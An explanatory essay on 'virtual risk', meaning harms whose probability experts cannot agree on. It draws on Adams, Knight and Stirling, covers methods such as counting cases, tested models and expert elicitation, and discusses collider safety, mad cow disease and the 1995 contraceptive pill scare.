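# Virtual risk: deciding what to do when science cannot yet put a probability on a harm

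## What a virtual risk is

A virtual risk is a possible harm whose probability scientists do not know or cannot agree on. John Adams, a geographer at University College London, named the category in the 1990s, while Britain was arguing over whether people could catch a fatal brain disease from beef. Governments often have to permit or forbid a pesticide, a medicine or a new food while some experts think it dangerous and others think it safe. The standard method of risk assessment multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, which the experts cannot supply in these cases.

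### Adams's three kinds of risk

Adams sorts risks by how people learn about them. People perceive some risks directly. A pedestrian who wants to cross a road, for example, looks at the traffic, judges its speed and crosses without calculating anything. People perceive other risks only through science. They need a microscope to see the cholera bacterium and training to understand what they see, and a family that does not know how cholera spreads has no reason to fear its own well. This second kind can be called measured risk, a harm whose probability is based on relevant frequencies or a tested model.

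A suspected carcinogen is a virtual risk. *Risky Business* (Adams, 1999) cites a 1983 US National Research Council report that put the number of known chemical substances at about 5 million. Laboratories had tested whether about 7,000 of them cause cancer in animals, and researchers had definitely linked fewer than 30 to cancer in humans. Experts who see tumours in rats given large doses of a substance can reasonably disagree about what it does to people who swallow traces of it.

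Adams draws the three kinds of risk as overlapping circles because the boundaries between them are blurred. A busy road can belong to two circles at once, as a danger people perceive directly and as one measured by accident statistics. In *Risk and Culture*, Adams (2016) describes residents who complain that the traffic outside their houses is dangerous, and highway engineers who respond with maps showing few or no accidents. Both groups are right. Accidents are rare partly because parents forbid their children to cross the road and old people are afraid to.

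The overlap was also meant to help settle a dispute. Adams (1997), in *Hard facts and erratic people*, recalled that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had failed in its last attempt at a report on risk management because the contributors could not agree whether risk was something actual, which scientists could measure, or something that cultures construct. Adams thought much of the dispute arose because people did not say which risks they were discussing. He took the word "virtual" from virtual reality, which can represent something real, like a simulator for training pilots, or something made up, like the arcade game Space Invaders. Adams (1998), in *Science cannot predict the future*, added that scientists usually dignify the virtual risks that interest them with the label "hypothesis".

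The definition hardly changed between these texts and the 2016 chapter, but the list of examples grew. In 1999 Adams listed global warming, numerous suspected carcinogens, and the link between mad cow disease and its human counterpart. By 2016 his examples also included low-level radiation, pesticide residues, hormone replacement therapy, mobile phones and passive smoking.

### Hazard, probability and expected value

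A hazard is anything that can cause harm, however small the chance that it will. A bottle of bleach in a locked cupboard is a hazard.

Probability has two common meanings. It can be a frequency, which is the share of a group of cases in which something happens. Britain's chief medical officer once published the yearly risk of dying in a road accident as 1 in 8,000, calculated by dividing the number of people killed in a year by the population. Probability can also be a degree of belief, which is how strongly someone expects an event, given what that person knows. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) imagines two men who assign different probabilities to drawing a red ball from the same urn of red and black balls. One knows only that the urn holds both colours, and if he has to bet he must treat the chances as equal. The other knows that there are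 three red balls for every black one, and puts the chance of red at 75 per cent.

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet on a fair die wins £12 on a six and loses £3 on any other number. Its expected value is 12 × 1/6 − 3 × 5/6, or minus 50 pence, so a player who took the bet many times would lose an average of about 50 pence per throw. The formula that Adams attributes to traditional risk assessors, magnitude of loss times frequency of loss, is the same sum with only the losses included.

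### What Knight and Stirling add

Knight argued that the way people arrive at a probability depends on how alike the available cases are. Throws of a die are so alike that anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing. Fires in buildings are less alike, so an insurer has to count past fires and then adjust for the building in question. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory has almost nothing to count, because no other extension is similar enough. Knight used the word "risk" only for situations like the die and the fires, where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases. He called situations like the factory decision "uncertainty".

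He did not think the distinction was sharp. He wrote that nothing is wholly unique, and that cases range by degrees from the insurer's tables to the manufacturer's hunch. He also conceded that the manufacturer estimates a probability and judges how far to trust it. Someone facing a single isolated decision will treat that estimate much like any other probability. But the manufacturer has no set of similar cases against which to check it.

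Adams equates measured risk with Knight's risk, and virtual risk with Knight's uncertainty, but the terms match only loosely. Knight's test is whether similar cases exist, while Adams's is whether scientists know the odds and agree on them. The manufacturer faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, though no scientist has ever disagreed about the factory, and epidemiologists can disagree about passive smoking even with hundreds of cases to study. A lack of similar cases is one reason why agreed odds may be missing, but there are others.

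Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, found more of them by asking about outcomes as well as probabilities. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, distinguishes four conditions:

| Condition | Possible outcomes | Their probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well defined | Well founded | Road accidents in a whole country |
| Uncertainty | Well defined | No firm basis | Cancer from traces of a suspected carcinogen |
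| Ambiguity | In dispute | Not the main difficulty | A modified crop, when one expert asks if it is safe and another if it is the best option |
| Ignorance | Partly unknown | Unknown | Damage to the ozone layer, before anyone had thought of it |

Stirling, like Knight, uses "uncertainty" to mean that probabilities are missing. He uses "ambiguity" to mean disagreement about which outcomes matter and how to describe or weigh them, which can persist even about events that have already happened. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for what Knight and Stirling call uncertainty. Stirling says that the labels are secondary and that the four conditions usually occur together, so the table is an aid to thinking rather than a way to sort cases into separate categories.

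The distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity still matters in practice because the remedies differ. More experiments may narrow the range of plausible cancer rates, but they can't settle how many farmland birds a country should give up for cheaper food. Adams's virtual circle includes both kinds of dispute without separating them. It mostly excludes ignorance in Stirling's sense, because scientists can't disagree about a harm that nobody has thought of.

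### Global warming and passive smoking

It is unclear how well two of Adams's own examples fit the category. In the 2016 chapter, he calls global warming virtual because the predictions come from models that grossly simplify extremely complex physical systems. This is a reason to be unsure how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the planet is warming or that people are the cause.

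In the late 1990s the classification was arguable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, said in 1995 only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. By 2013 the panel rated it extremely likely, meaning a probability of at least 95 per cent, that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The central claim therefore had a published probability with wide scientific support three years before Adams's chapter appeared, and by his own definition it no longer belonged in the virtual circle. Adams also contradicts his diagram a few pages later, when he mentions global warming in passing as an example of an "established" risk.

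Much about the climate remained uncertain, including the size of future warming and the damage it would do in particular places. Smith and Stern (2011), a statistician and an economist, treat climate policy as risk management and distinguish several kinds of uncertainty, such as imprecision, intractability and indeterminism. Their approach lets a government rely on what is settled while it plans for what is not, which is not possible when the whole problem is placed in a single circle marked "virtual".

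Passive smoking is in the circle but not in Adams's 1999 list, which is odd because experts and newspapers had clashed over it the year before. *A Whiff of Risk* (1998), in the American magazine *Reason*, compared two headlines about the same study, which covered 650 non-smokers with lung cancer and 1,542 people without it. The headline in the London *Telegraph* was that passive smoking does not cause cancer. A day later, the headline on a World Health Organization press release was that it does. *Reason* concluded that both headlines went beyond the evidence, and that any effect might be too small for epidemiology ever to confirm or rule out.

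Twelve years later, researchers used 2004 data from 192 countries to estimate that secondhand smoke caused more than 600,000 deaths a year, as Respectful Insolence's *The toll due to secondhand smoke* (2010) reported. Such estimates are uncertain. SkepDoc's *Clearing the Air* describes an estimate of 63,000 deaths a year in the United States as a best guess, extrapolated from pooled studies, some of which did not reach statistical significance. It adds that nobody knows the dose below which exposure is safe. But uncertainty about the death toll or the effect of slight exposure does not cast doubt on whether heavy exposure harms people. Adams's 2016 diagram does not make this distinction, and it was out of date on the main question of whether heavy exposure is harmful.

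The definition is part of the problem. The Cato Institute, the American think tank that first published most of Adams's 1999 text, summarised virtual risks as those whose "nature or magnitude" scientists do not know or cannot agree on. Under this wording, disagreement about magnitude alone is enough to make a risk virtual. Specialists hardly ever all agree on the magnitude of a harm, so on a broad reading almost every risk is virtual. Adams also does not say how many scientists must dissent for there to be a disagreement, or whether they need to have worked on the subject.

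In practice, whoever draws the diagram decides where each risk goes, and their own opinions can influence the decision. Adams has written that working on his 1995 book *Risk* turned him from a firm believer in man-made global warming into an "agnostic", because most of the explanations seemed to him too crude for something as complex as the climate. Where he placed global warming may therefore reflect his own doubts as much as any disagreement among climatologists. That would fit his view that everyone, including scientists, sees virtual risks through a cultural filter.

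Companies also have a stake in which risks count as virtual, because a company whose product is under suspicion gains time for as long as the public believes the experts are divided. Stirling finds highly self-serving readings of uncertainty in the regulatory histories of asbestos, tobacco, lead in petrol and fossil fuels. Adams writes that medical statisticians exposed the dangers of asbestos and smoking only after overcoming resistance from the industries that profited from both. SkepDoc complains of the opposite abuse, in which campaigners use the lack of a safe threshold, by itself, to argue for total bans on smoking. Calling a harm virtual is therefore a factual claim about the state of a science, and nobody can check it unless it specifies a date and a precise question.

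### Whether "virtual" means imaginary

Critics can complain that the term "virtual risk" belittles the people who may be hurt. Adams gave them some grounds by calling virtual risks products of the imagination and writing in 1999 that they "may or may not be imaginary". In the later chapter, he replies that all risk is perceived, because risk refers to the future and the future exists only in the imagination. He therefore considers the contrast between real and merely perceived risks false.

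This answers the charge that he singles out some risks as fantasies. But if every risk is imagined, imagination cannot distinguish a suspected carcinogen from cholera, so the difference must lie in the evidence. An estimate of harm exists in someone's mind, whereas whether a chemical causes tumours does not depend on what people believe. "Virtual" describes the estimate and leaves open whether the harm will prove real.

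Harms move between the kinds of risk as estimates change. The physician John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak of 1854 to a water pump in Soho, about three decades before laboratory scientists identified the bacterium responsible. Adams observes that cholera is rarely discussed as a risk now that its causes are well understood. Harms can also move the other way. In his account, a British warning about contraceptive pills in 1995 turned a measured risk into a virtual one, and the human form of mad cow disease became a virtual risk again in 1998, after a consensus on its cause had seemed close.

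At first, nobody recognised the danger to the ozone layer. The chemicals that damaged it seemed inert and benign, and, as Stirling recounted in *Nature* in 2010, the early warnings came from dissenting voices rather than from any formal list of possible risks. American satellites were already taking low readings over the Antarctic, but programmers had instructed the computers to reject any figure outside a set range, so they discarded the evidence for the ozone hole along with the errors.

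## How a harm gets a probability, and where the methods fail

Once scientists suspect a harm, they can put a probability on it in three ways. They can count how often it has happened before, use a model that has passed tests to calculate how often it should happen, or ask experts for their judgement. Many published estimates combine these methods. A harm remains a virtual risk when none of the methods produces a figure that specialists accept.

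### Counting past cases

Counting works when there are many past cases, people agree on what to count, and conditions change slowly, as with car accidents. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the number of people killed on American roads in 2025 at 36,640, 6.7 per cent fewer than in 2024. Dividing that number by a population of about 340 million gives a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 9,300, without requiring a theory of why cars crash.

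But the figure describes a group, and may fit hardly anyone in it. Statisticians call this group a reference class, and every person belongs to many of them. Adams collected road safety findings that show how much the choice of group matters. A young man is 100 times as likely as a middle-aged woman to be in a severe crash. Someone driving at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is 134 times as likely to die as someone driving at 10 a.m. The risk of death is 20 times higher at two and a half times the legal alcohol limit, and 10 times higher for people with a personality disorder.

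If these factors were independent, a driver with all four would be about 2.7 million times as likely to crash as a driver with none. Adams points out that they aren't, because drunken young men are a larger share of the traffic in the early hours of Sunday. Instead of multiplying, an analyst could count only the drivers with all four, but there would be few of them, and the next driver would differ from them in some fifth way.

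The choice of class can reverse a comparison. Flying looks much safer than driving if the death rates are 0.6 per billion miles by air and 24 by road. Adams reports a calculation by Leonard Evans of the General Motors Research Laboratory, who instead compared airline passengers with sober, belted 40-year-olds driving large cars on rural motorways. Over 600 miles, these drivers were slightly less likely to die than the passengers. Over 300 miles, flying was about twice as dangerous as driving, because most air crashes happen at take-off or landing, and a shorter flight still includes both.

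Whether a risk appears to rise or fall can also depend on the unit used to measure it. National Academies Press' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives the example of American coal mines between 1950 and 1970. Accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per miner rose slightly, because machines allowed fewer miners to dig the same amount of coal. A government that needs coal and a union that represents miners could each quote a correct figure and disagree about whether mining had become safer.

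Counting is least useful for new technologies and rare disasters. Suppose 1,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none dies from it. If the true risk of death were 3 in 1,000, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no deaths in a trial this size. The result therefore can't rule out that the drug would kill 3,000 of every million users. Larger trials narrow the range of possible risks, but we can't run trials of a disaster that could happen only once.

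### Calculating from a tested model

Astronomers have never watched an asteroid 140 metres or more across hit the Earth, but they can estimate how often such impacts happen by counting asteroids and calculating their paths. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) started from a model of the asteroid population that corrects for objects that telescope surveys miss. They used the model to generate 5 million imaginary asteroids and simulated each one's path over 150 years with spacecraft navigation software, and three of them hit the Earth.

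Three hits in 750 million asteroid-years is a probability of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. By mid-2023, surveys had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size, about 46 per cent of an estimated 22,800. Multiplying that estimated total by the probability per asteroid gives about 9 impacts every 100,000 years.

The result depends on only three hits, so one more or one fewer would change it to 12 or 6. Earlier estimates, which Nugent and colleagues trace back to 1941, range from 1 to 50 impacts every 100,000 years. They call these estimates roughly constant despite the fifty-fold range, though the four most recent all lie between 1 and 9. The calculation also leaves out objects that surveys rarely see. Astronomers know less about comets that take a very long time to orbit the Sun, and when Nugent's team did its work, they had found only two objects from outside the solar system. The damage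 is harder to estimate than the chance of an impact because nobody can check a model of worldwide cooling against a recent example.

The same laws of motion can give the probability that a single asteroid will hit Earth. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4*, a telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It is about 60 metres across. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the estimates changed. On 18 February 2025 the chance of an impact in December 2032 was 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5 per cent the next day and 0.28 per cent the day after, and it soon fell to 0.004 per cent.

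None of these figures was a mistake. Early observations leave a long band of places where the asteroid could be on the day of the possible impact. If the band is 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth inside it and every position equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shrink the band to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent. It falls to near zero once the band no longer includes the Earth.

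Astronomers took another year to rule out the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon instead. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that this chance stood at 4 per cent until the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026. The new observations reduced the uncertainty in its position from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). Astronomers could agree on each revision because they already agreed on how an observation should change the probability.

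Engineers also calculate the chance of accidents that have never happened, such as a new kind of reactor failure. In a fault tree, they list the component failures that could combine to cause the accident, estimate the probability of each from experience, and combine the probabilities. If two safety pumps each fail once in 1,000 emergencies, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million emergencies. But if a flood disables both pumps in 1 emergency out of 10,000, the true figure is about 100 times higher. National Academies Press lists such shared causes among the factors analysts tend to leave out, along with human error and people's tendency to become less vigilant once a machine does the monitoring.

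### Cancer at low doses

Calculation is much less reliable when nobody has tested the model in the range that matters. Toxicologists who suspect that a chemical causes cancer usually give rats large doses, because small doses would cause too few tumours to detect. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, a study of 10,000 rats would find one extra tumour on average, which toxicologists could not distinguish from the tumours that rats develop anyway.

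The toxicologists then have to convert the result from rats to people and from large doses to small ones. Adams takes his figures for both steps from the US National Research Council. Different methods of converting between species can give factors that differ by as much as 35 times, and the Council found no established scientific basis for choosing one method over another. To convert from large doses to small ones, researchers have to draw a curve from the animal data down to the doses that people receive, often with only one data point and almost never with more than two.

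Suppose that a test dose gives tumours to 10 per cent of animals, and that people receive a thousandth of that dose. To keep the example simple, suppose also that people and animals are equally sensitive. The answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve:

| Model | What happens as the dose falls | Risk at a thousandth of the test dose |
|---|---|---|
| Supralinear | Risk falls more slowly than the dose (here, with its square root) | About 1 in 300 |
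| Linear | Risk falls in proportion to the dose | 1 in 10,000 |
| Sublinear | Risk falls faster than the dose (here, with its square) | 1 in 10 million |
| Threshold | Risk is zero below a certain dose | Zero, if the exposure is below the threshold |

All four curves fit the animal result perfectly, but in a city of a million people, the supralinear curve implies about 3,000 cancers and the sublinear curve probably none. The Council found the same pattern when it compared five models, including two sublinear ones. The models roughly agreed at high doses, but their estimates could differ by factors of 10,000 or more at typical human exposures.

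Adams concludes that cultural filters, rather than science, decide which model people choose. His own account offers some evidence for this, since regulated industries in the United States often proposed sublinear models, which make their products look safer. But he underrates what biology can contribute. If a chemical damages DNA, a single mutation might start a tumour, which is a reason to expect some risk at any dose. There is reason to expect a threshold when a chemical causes cancer by repeatedly injuring tissue, because it may not cause cancer until the injuries outpace the body's repairs.

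Individual scientists are usually not free to choose a dose-response model. Laws and written conventions often specify which one a risk assessor should prefer (MacGillivray, 2019, *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*). This makes assessments more consistent, but it moves the judgement to the institution that writes the rule. By Adams's account, US agencies in 1999 preferred the linear model for all carcinogens, while European agencies used thresholds for those that do not directly affect DNA.

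The two sides have since moved closer together on the biology. Under guidelines that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2005, assessors draw a straight line down from the animal data if a chemical causes mutations, or if they do not know how it causes cancer. They can use a nonlinear method when they have good evidence about the mechanism. Also in 2005, the European Food Safety Authority set out an approach that does not estimate a probability of harm for carcinogens that damage DNA. It divides a dose that causes a small increase in tumours in animals by the dose people receive. A ratio of 10,000 or more is generally of low concern.

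Both approaches let regulators act, but neither shows the true risk at low doses. When an American assessor uses the straight line because the mechanism is unknown, the resulting "1 in 10,000" comes partly from a rule about what to do in ignorance. MacGillivray would rather have assessors run several models and report how far the results differ. Decision makers would then have to work with a range of probabilities, and there are separate decision rules for doing so.

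### Asking experts

When analysts have little data and no tested model, they have to ask experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this practice by arguing that doing nothing is also a choice. It gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to cite, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

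Some experts are very good at judging probabilities. When American weather forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. National Academies Press attributes their accuracy to making many forecasts of the same kind, having good statistics and computer predictions to start from, and quickly learning whether they were right. Most risk assessors have none of these advantages. Civil engineers did not normally estimate the chance that a finished dam would fail, for example, although about 1 in 300 failed when first filled with water.

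The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for finding out which experts to trust. The analyst first asks each expert a set of test questions, often about ten, from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert should think that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low number, an equal chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one.

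The analyst then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall where they should, with about nine out of ten between the low and high numbers. Informativeness measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert could capture every true value by giving uselessly wide ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, which can be zero if the expert's accuracy is too poor, and uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

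Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies. The weighted average did better than a simple average in 32 of them, but this was an easy test because it used the same questions that had set the weights. When they set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted average still did better in 26 studies. Its ranges were about half as wide in informational terms, but its statistical accuracy was somewhat lower than the simple average's. The advantage therefore depends on valuing precision as well as accuracy.

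The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones. This is plausible for an engineer who answers questions about old pipes before estimating when a similar pipe will burst. It is harder to defend for an unprecedented event, such as an AI catastrophe, because there are no closely similar questions with known answers to test experts on. Scoring can reveal that experts are overconfident, but it doesn't add to the evidence they have.

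### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an agreed calculation can be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the figure in the report. P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

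Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then just under one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10 per cent. It matters for tiny probabilities because almost any alternative figure is larger.

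A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

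Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strangelets. One analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year for the RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. The error term would then stay below the published figure only if the chance of disaster, given an error in the argument, were less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

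The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions, but anyone alive to do the calculation would be on a surviving planet even if such collisions usually destroyed planets. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk from colliders in general was less than 1 in a trillion per year. Finding the flaw did not reveal a danger, which is relevant to choosing a value for P(X|not A).

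The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds for this, although Michelangelo Mangano of CERN spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. But nobody could be that sure that the argument for the collider's safety was sound. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million to stay within that limit. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

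The physicists' best answer had appeared a few months earlier. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compared the collider with cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the energy of the collider's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 runs of the collider's entire planned programme, and the Sun has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

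Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a product of the collider could be slow enough to stay. They reply that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. A neutral one might not, but it would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see them. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection has little force here, because people on Earth would survive the destruction of a distant star.

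This argument does not depend on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which physicists widely accept but have not confirmed by direct observation, so it can still hold if that theory is wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that having more than one argument makes the case much stronger. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. These arguments are not fully independent, however, since the same physicists worked on them and an error about how black holes behave could affect more than one.

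The formula shows that a reported risk of one in a billion should persuade readers only as far as they trust the argument behind it, and that calculating it to more decimal places will not help. Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks instead, with one team trying to measure the risk and another trying to prove that the danger is real. The formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because nobody had a good basis for the 0.15 per cent, and a critic who doubts 10<sup>-40</sup> should also doubt any confident figure for what happens if the physics is wrong.

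## What people do when scientists disagree: mad cow disease and the 1995 pill scare

In Britain in the 1990s, shoppers had to decide whether to eat beef, and women had to decide whether to keep taking a contraceptive pill, before scientists agreed on how dangerous either was. By contrast, few people had to change their habits while physicists argued about black holes.

### Mad cow disease

British vets identified a new disease in cattle in 1986. They named it bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) because it leaves tiny, sponge-like holes in the brain, and newspapers called it mad cow disease. It became an epidemic because cattle were eating feed made partly from the remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it, but many experts expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had apparently never harmed anyone who ate lamb.

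The government took precautions anyway. It banned the feed in 1988, and in 1989 it banned brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food. But ministers did not share all their reasons. Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament, records a later agriculture minister, Nick Brown, saying that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about human health. Richard Southwood, who led the first expert committee on BSE, had not recommended an offal ban that year. Adams quotes him as explaining that "we felt it was a no-goer", because the agriculture ministry already considered his proposals radical.

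In May 1990 scientists reported a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, a hint that BSE might spread to other species through food. Days later the agriculture minister, John Gummer, gave his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. In December 1995 Douglas Hogg, by then the agriculture minister, was still saying that it was safe. Three people died that year of what doctors later recognised as a human form of BSE, according to the official count, NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025).

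On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. Doctors had found ten unusually young patients with a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, or vCJD, which is always fatal. Beef sales fell sharply in Britain and even further in Germany, whose government maintained that the country had no BSE. The British government then had about 2 million cattle slaughtered.

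Scientists still disagreed in the summer of 1997. The *British Medical Journal* stated that nobody knew how, "or indeed if", BSE reached humans. That August John Collinge, a leading researcher, told the London *Times* that vCJD could become "an epidemic of biblical proportions", with tens of thousands of cases, though he added that nobody knew whether this would happen. Three days later Christopher Booker, a columnist at the *Sunday Telegraph*, mocked the scientists for predicting an epidemic that had not appeared, and complained that the cost had passed £5 billion.

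There had been 23 cases of variant CJD by January 1998. The victims had no job or eating habit in common, which Adams thought weakened the evidence for a link to beef. But nearly everyone in Britain had eaten beef, so eating it could hardly distinguish the victims from anyone else. *Variant CJD* (Ritchie, Peden and Barria, 2021) describes experiments, mostly on animals, that have since confirmed the link.

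In July 2000, when 76 cases of human mad cow disease were known, government advisers calculated that the number was rising by 20 to 30 per cent a year (Walgate, *Human mad cow disease rising*). Deaths peaked that year at 28. Britain has now had 178 deaths, the last in 2016.

Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, count 232 cases worldwide. They estimate a 48 per cent chance that Britain will have no further cases, and expect an average of 2.7 more. A 2010 model had a median forecast of 390 more, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Some doubt remains because about 1 in 2,000 to 4,000 British appendixes contain abnormal prion protein, the material associated with the disease. In a population of 60 million, that would be 15,000 to 30,000 people. But pathologists also found the protein in samples taken before 1980, before anyone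 had recorded BSE, so its presence may not mean that these people are infected. Even in a deliberately pessimistic scenario, Roberts and colleagues projected only about 65 more cases.

Some precautions have outlived the epidemic. Vets confirmed BSE in a Scottish cow in August 2026 (Case, 2026, *Classical BSE case confirmed in Dumfries and Galloway*), and by early October the Philippines had stopped importing British beef (Food Safety News, 2026, *BSE case prompts the Philippines to ban UK beef*).

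### Were the precautions justified at the time?

Whether the precautions were reasonable depends on what ministers knew when they chose them, not on the death toll, which they did not yet know. In 1988 they knew that BSE killed cattle, that most of the population ate beef, and that an infection might take many years to show. They could also ban offal without changing anyone's diet much. These were good reasons to act before there was any evidence of human cases, and arguably to act a year sooner.

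Booker's argument that the epidemic had failed to appear was weak even in 1997, and Collinge was right that the early count could not rule out a disaster. Ten people died in 1996 and ten in 1997, but deaths from a slow disease can stay level while most of its victims are still well. Roberts and colleagues now estimate that vCJD took an average of 12 years to develop, so a typical person infected in 1989 would have fallen ill in 2001. The 23 deaths by the end of 1997 were 13 per cent of the eventual total.

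The epidemic he feared would have come mostly from meat people had eaten years earlier, before the bans took full effect, so even if he was right, beef was not necessarily dangerous in 1997. No new restriction could undo that exposure, so the case for the later measures depended on how much infection was still reaching people.

Adams writes that the government justified the mass slaughter as a way to restore public confidence rather than to contain the disease. There was a better argument for killing the older cattle. BSE takes years to develop in cattle too, and no practical test could detect it in a live animal, so keeping older cattle out of the food supply removed those most likely to be infectious.

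The December 1997 ban on selling beef on the bone is much harder to defend. Government advisers had estimated a 5 per cent chance that such meat would cause one human case in the following year, or 0.05 expected cases. The estimate was uncertain because nobody knew the infectious dose, but it would have had to be 100 times too low for the ban to prevent five cases a year. Newspapers ran many stories about shoppers rushing to buy the meat before the ban began. Unlike the people who ate burgers in the 1980s, these shoppers had heard about the risk and could avoid it.

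The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, examined the government's record up to March 1996. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) describes the precautions as sensible, but not always timely or properly enforced. It rejects the charge that the agriculture ministry favoured farmers over consumers. It finds that the government did not lie, because officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. They were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake.

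Besides misleading shoppers with that campaign, officials failed to tell the people enforcing the offal rules that human lives might depend on them. Many of those people were less rigorous because they thought BSE could not hurt anyone. Some public statements called beef safe without adding that this assumed the offal had been properly removed. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the public took these statements to mean that people could not catch BSE, and so felt betrayed in March 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that the government had "misled the public for years". Both accounts can be true, since officials can mislead people by leaving a condition out of a statement they believe.

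### The pill scare

On 19 October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein that older pills did. It relied on three unpublished studies. The Chief Medical Officer, Kenneth Calman, defended the decision four days later. He wrote in *Anatomy of a Pill scare* (Calman, 1995) that the department had timed letters to reach doctors on the morning of the warning, but broadcasters got the news first. He advised women to continue their current course and contact a doctor before it ended, and said that pregnancy was far riskier than any pill.

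The doubling was a relative risk, which compares one group's risk with another's. The absolute risk, the chance that a given woman would have a clot in a year, rose from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Adams cites an estimate of two extra deaths a year, for a total of four. About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills, so an extra 1 in 7,000 would mean about 200 more clots a year. The committee had a reason to tell women about a risk they could avoid by switching to an older pill.

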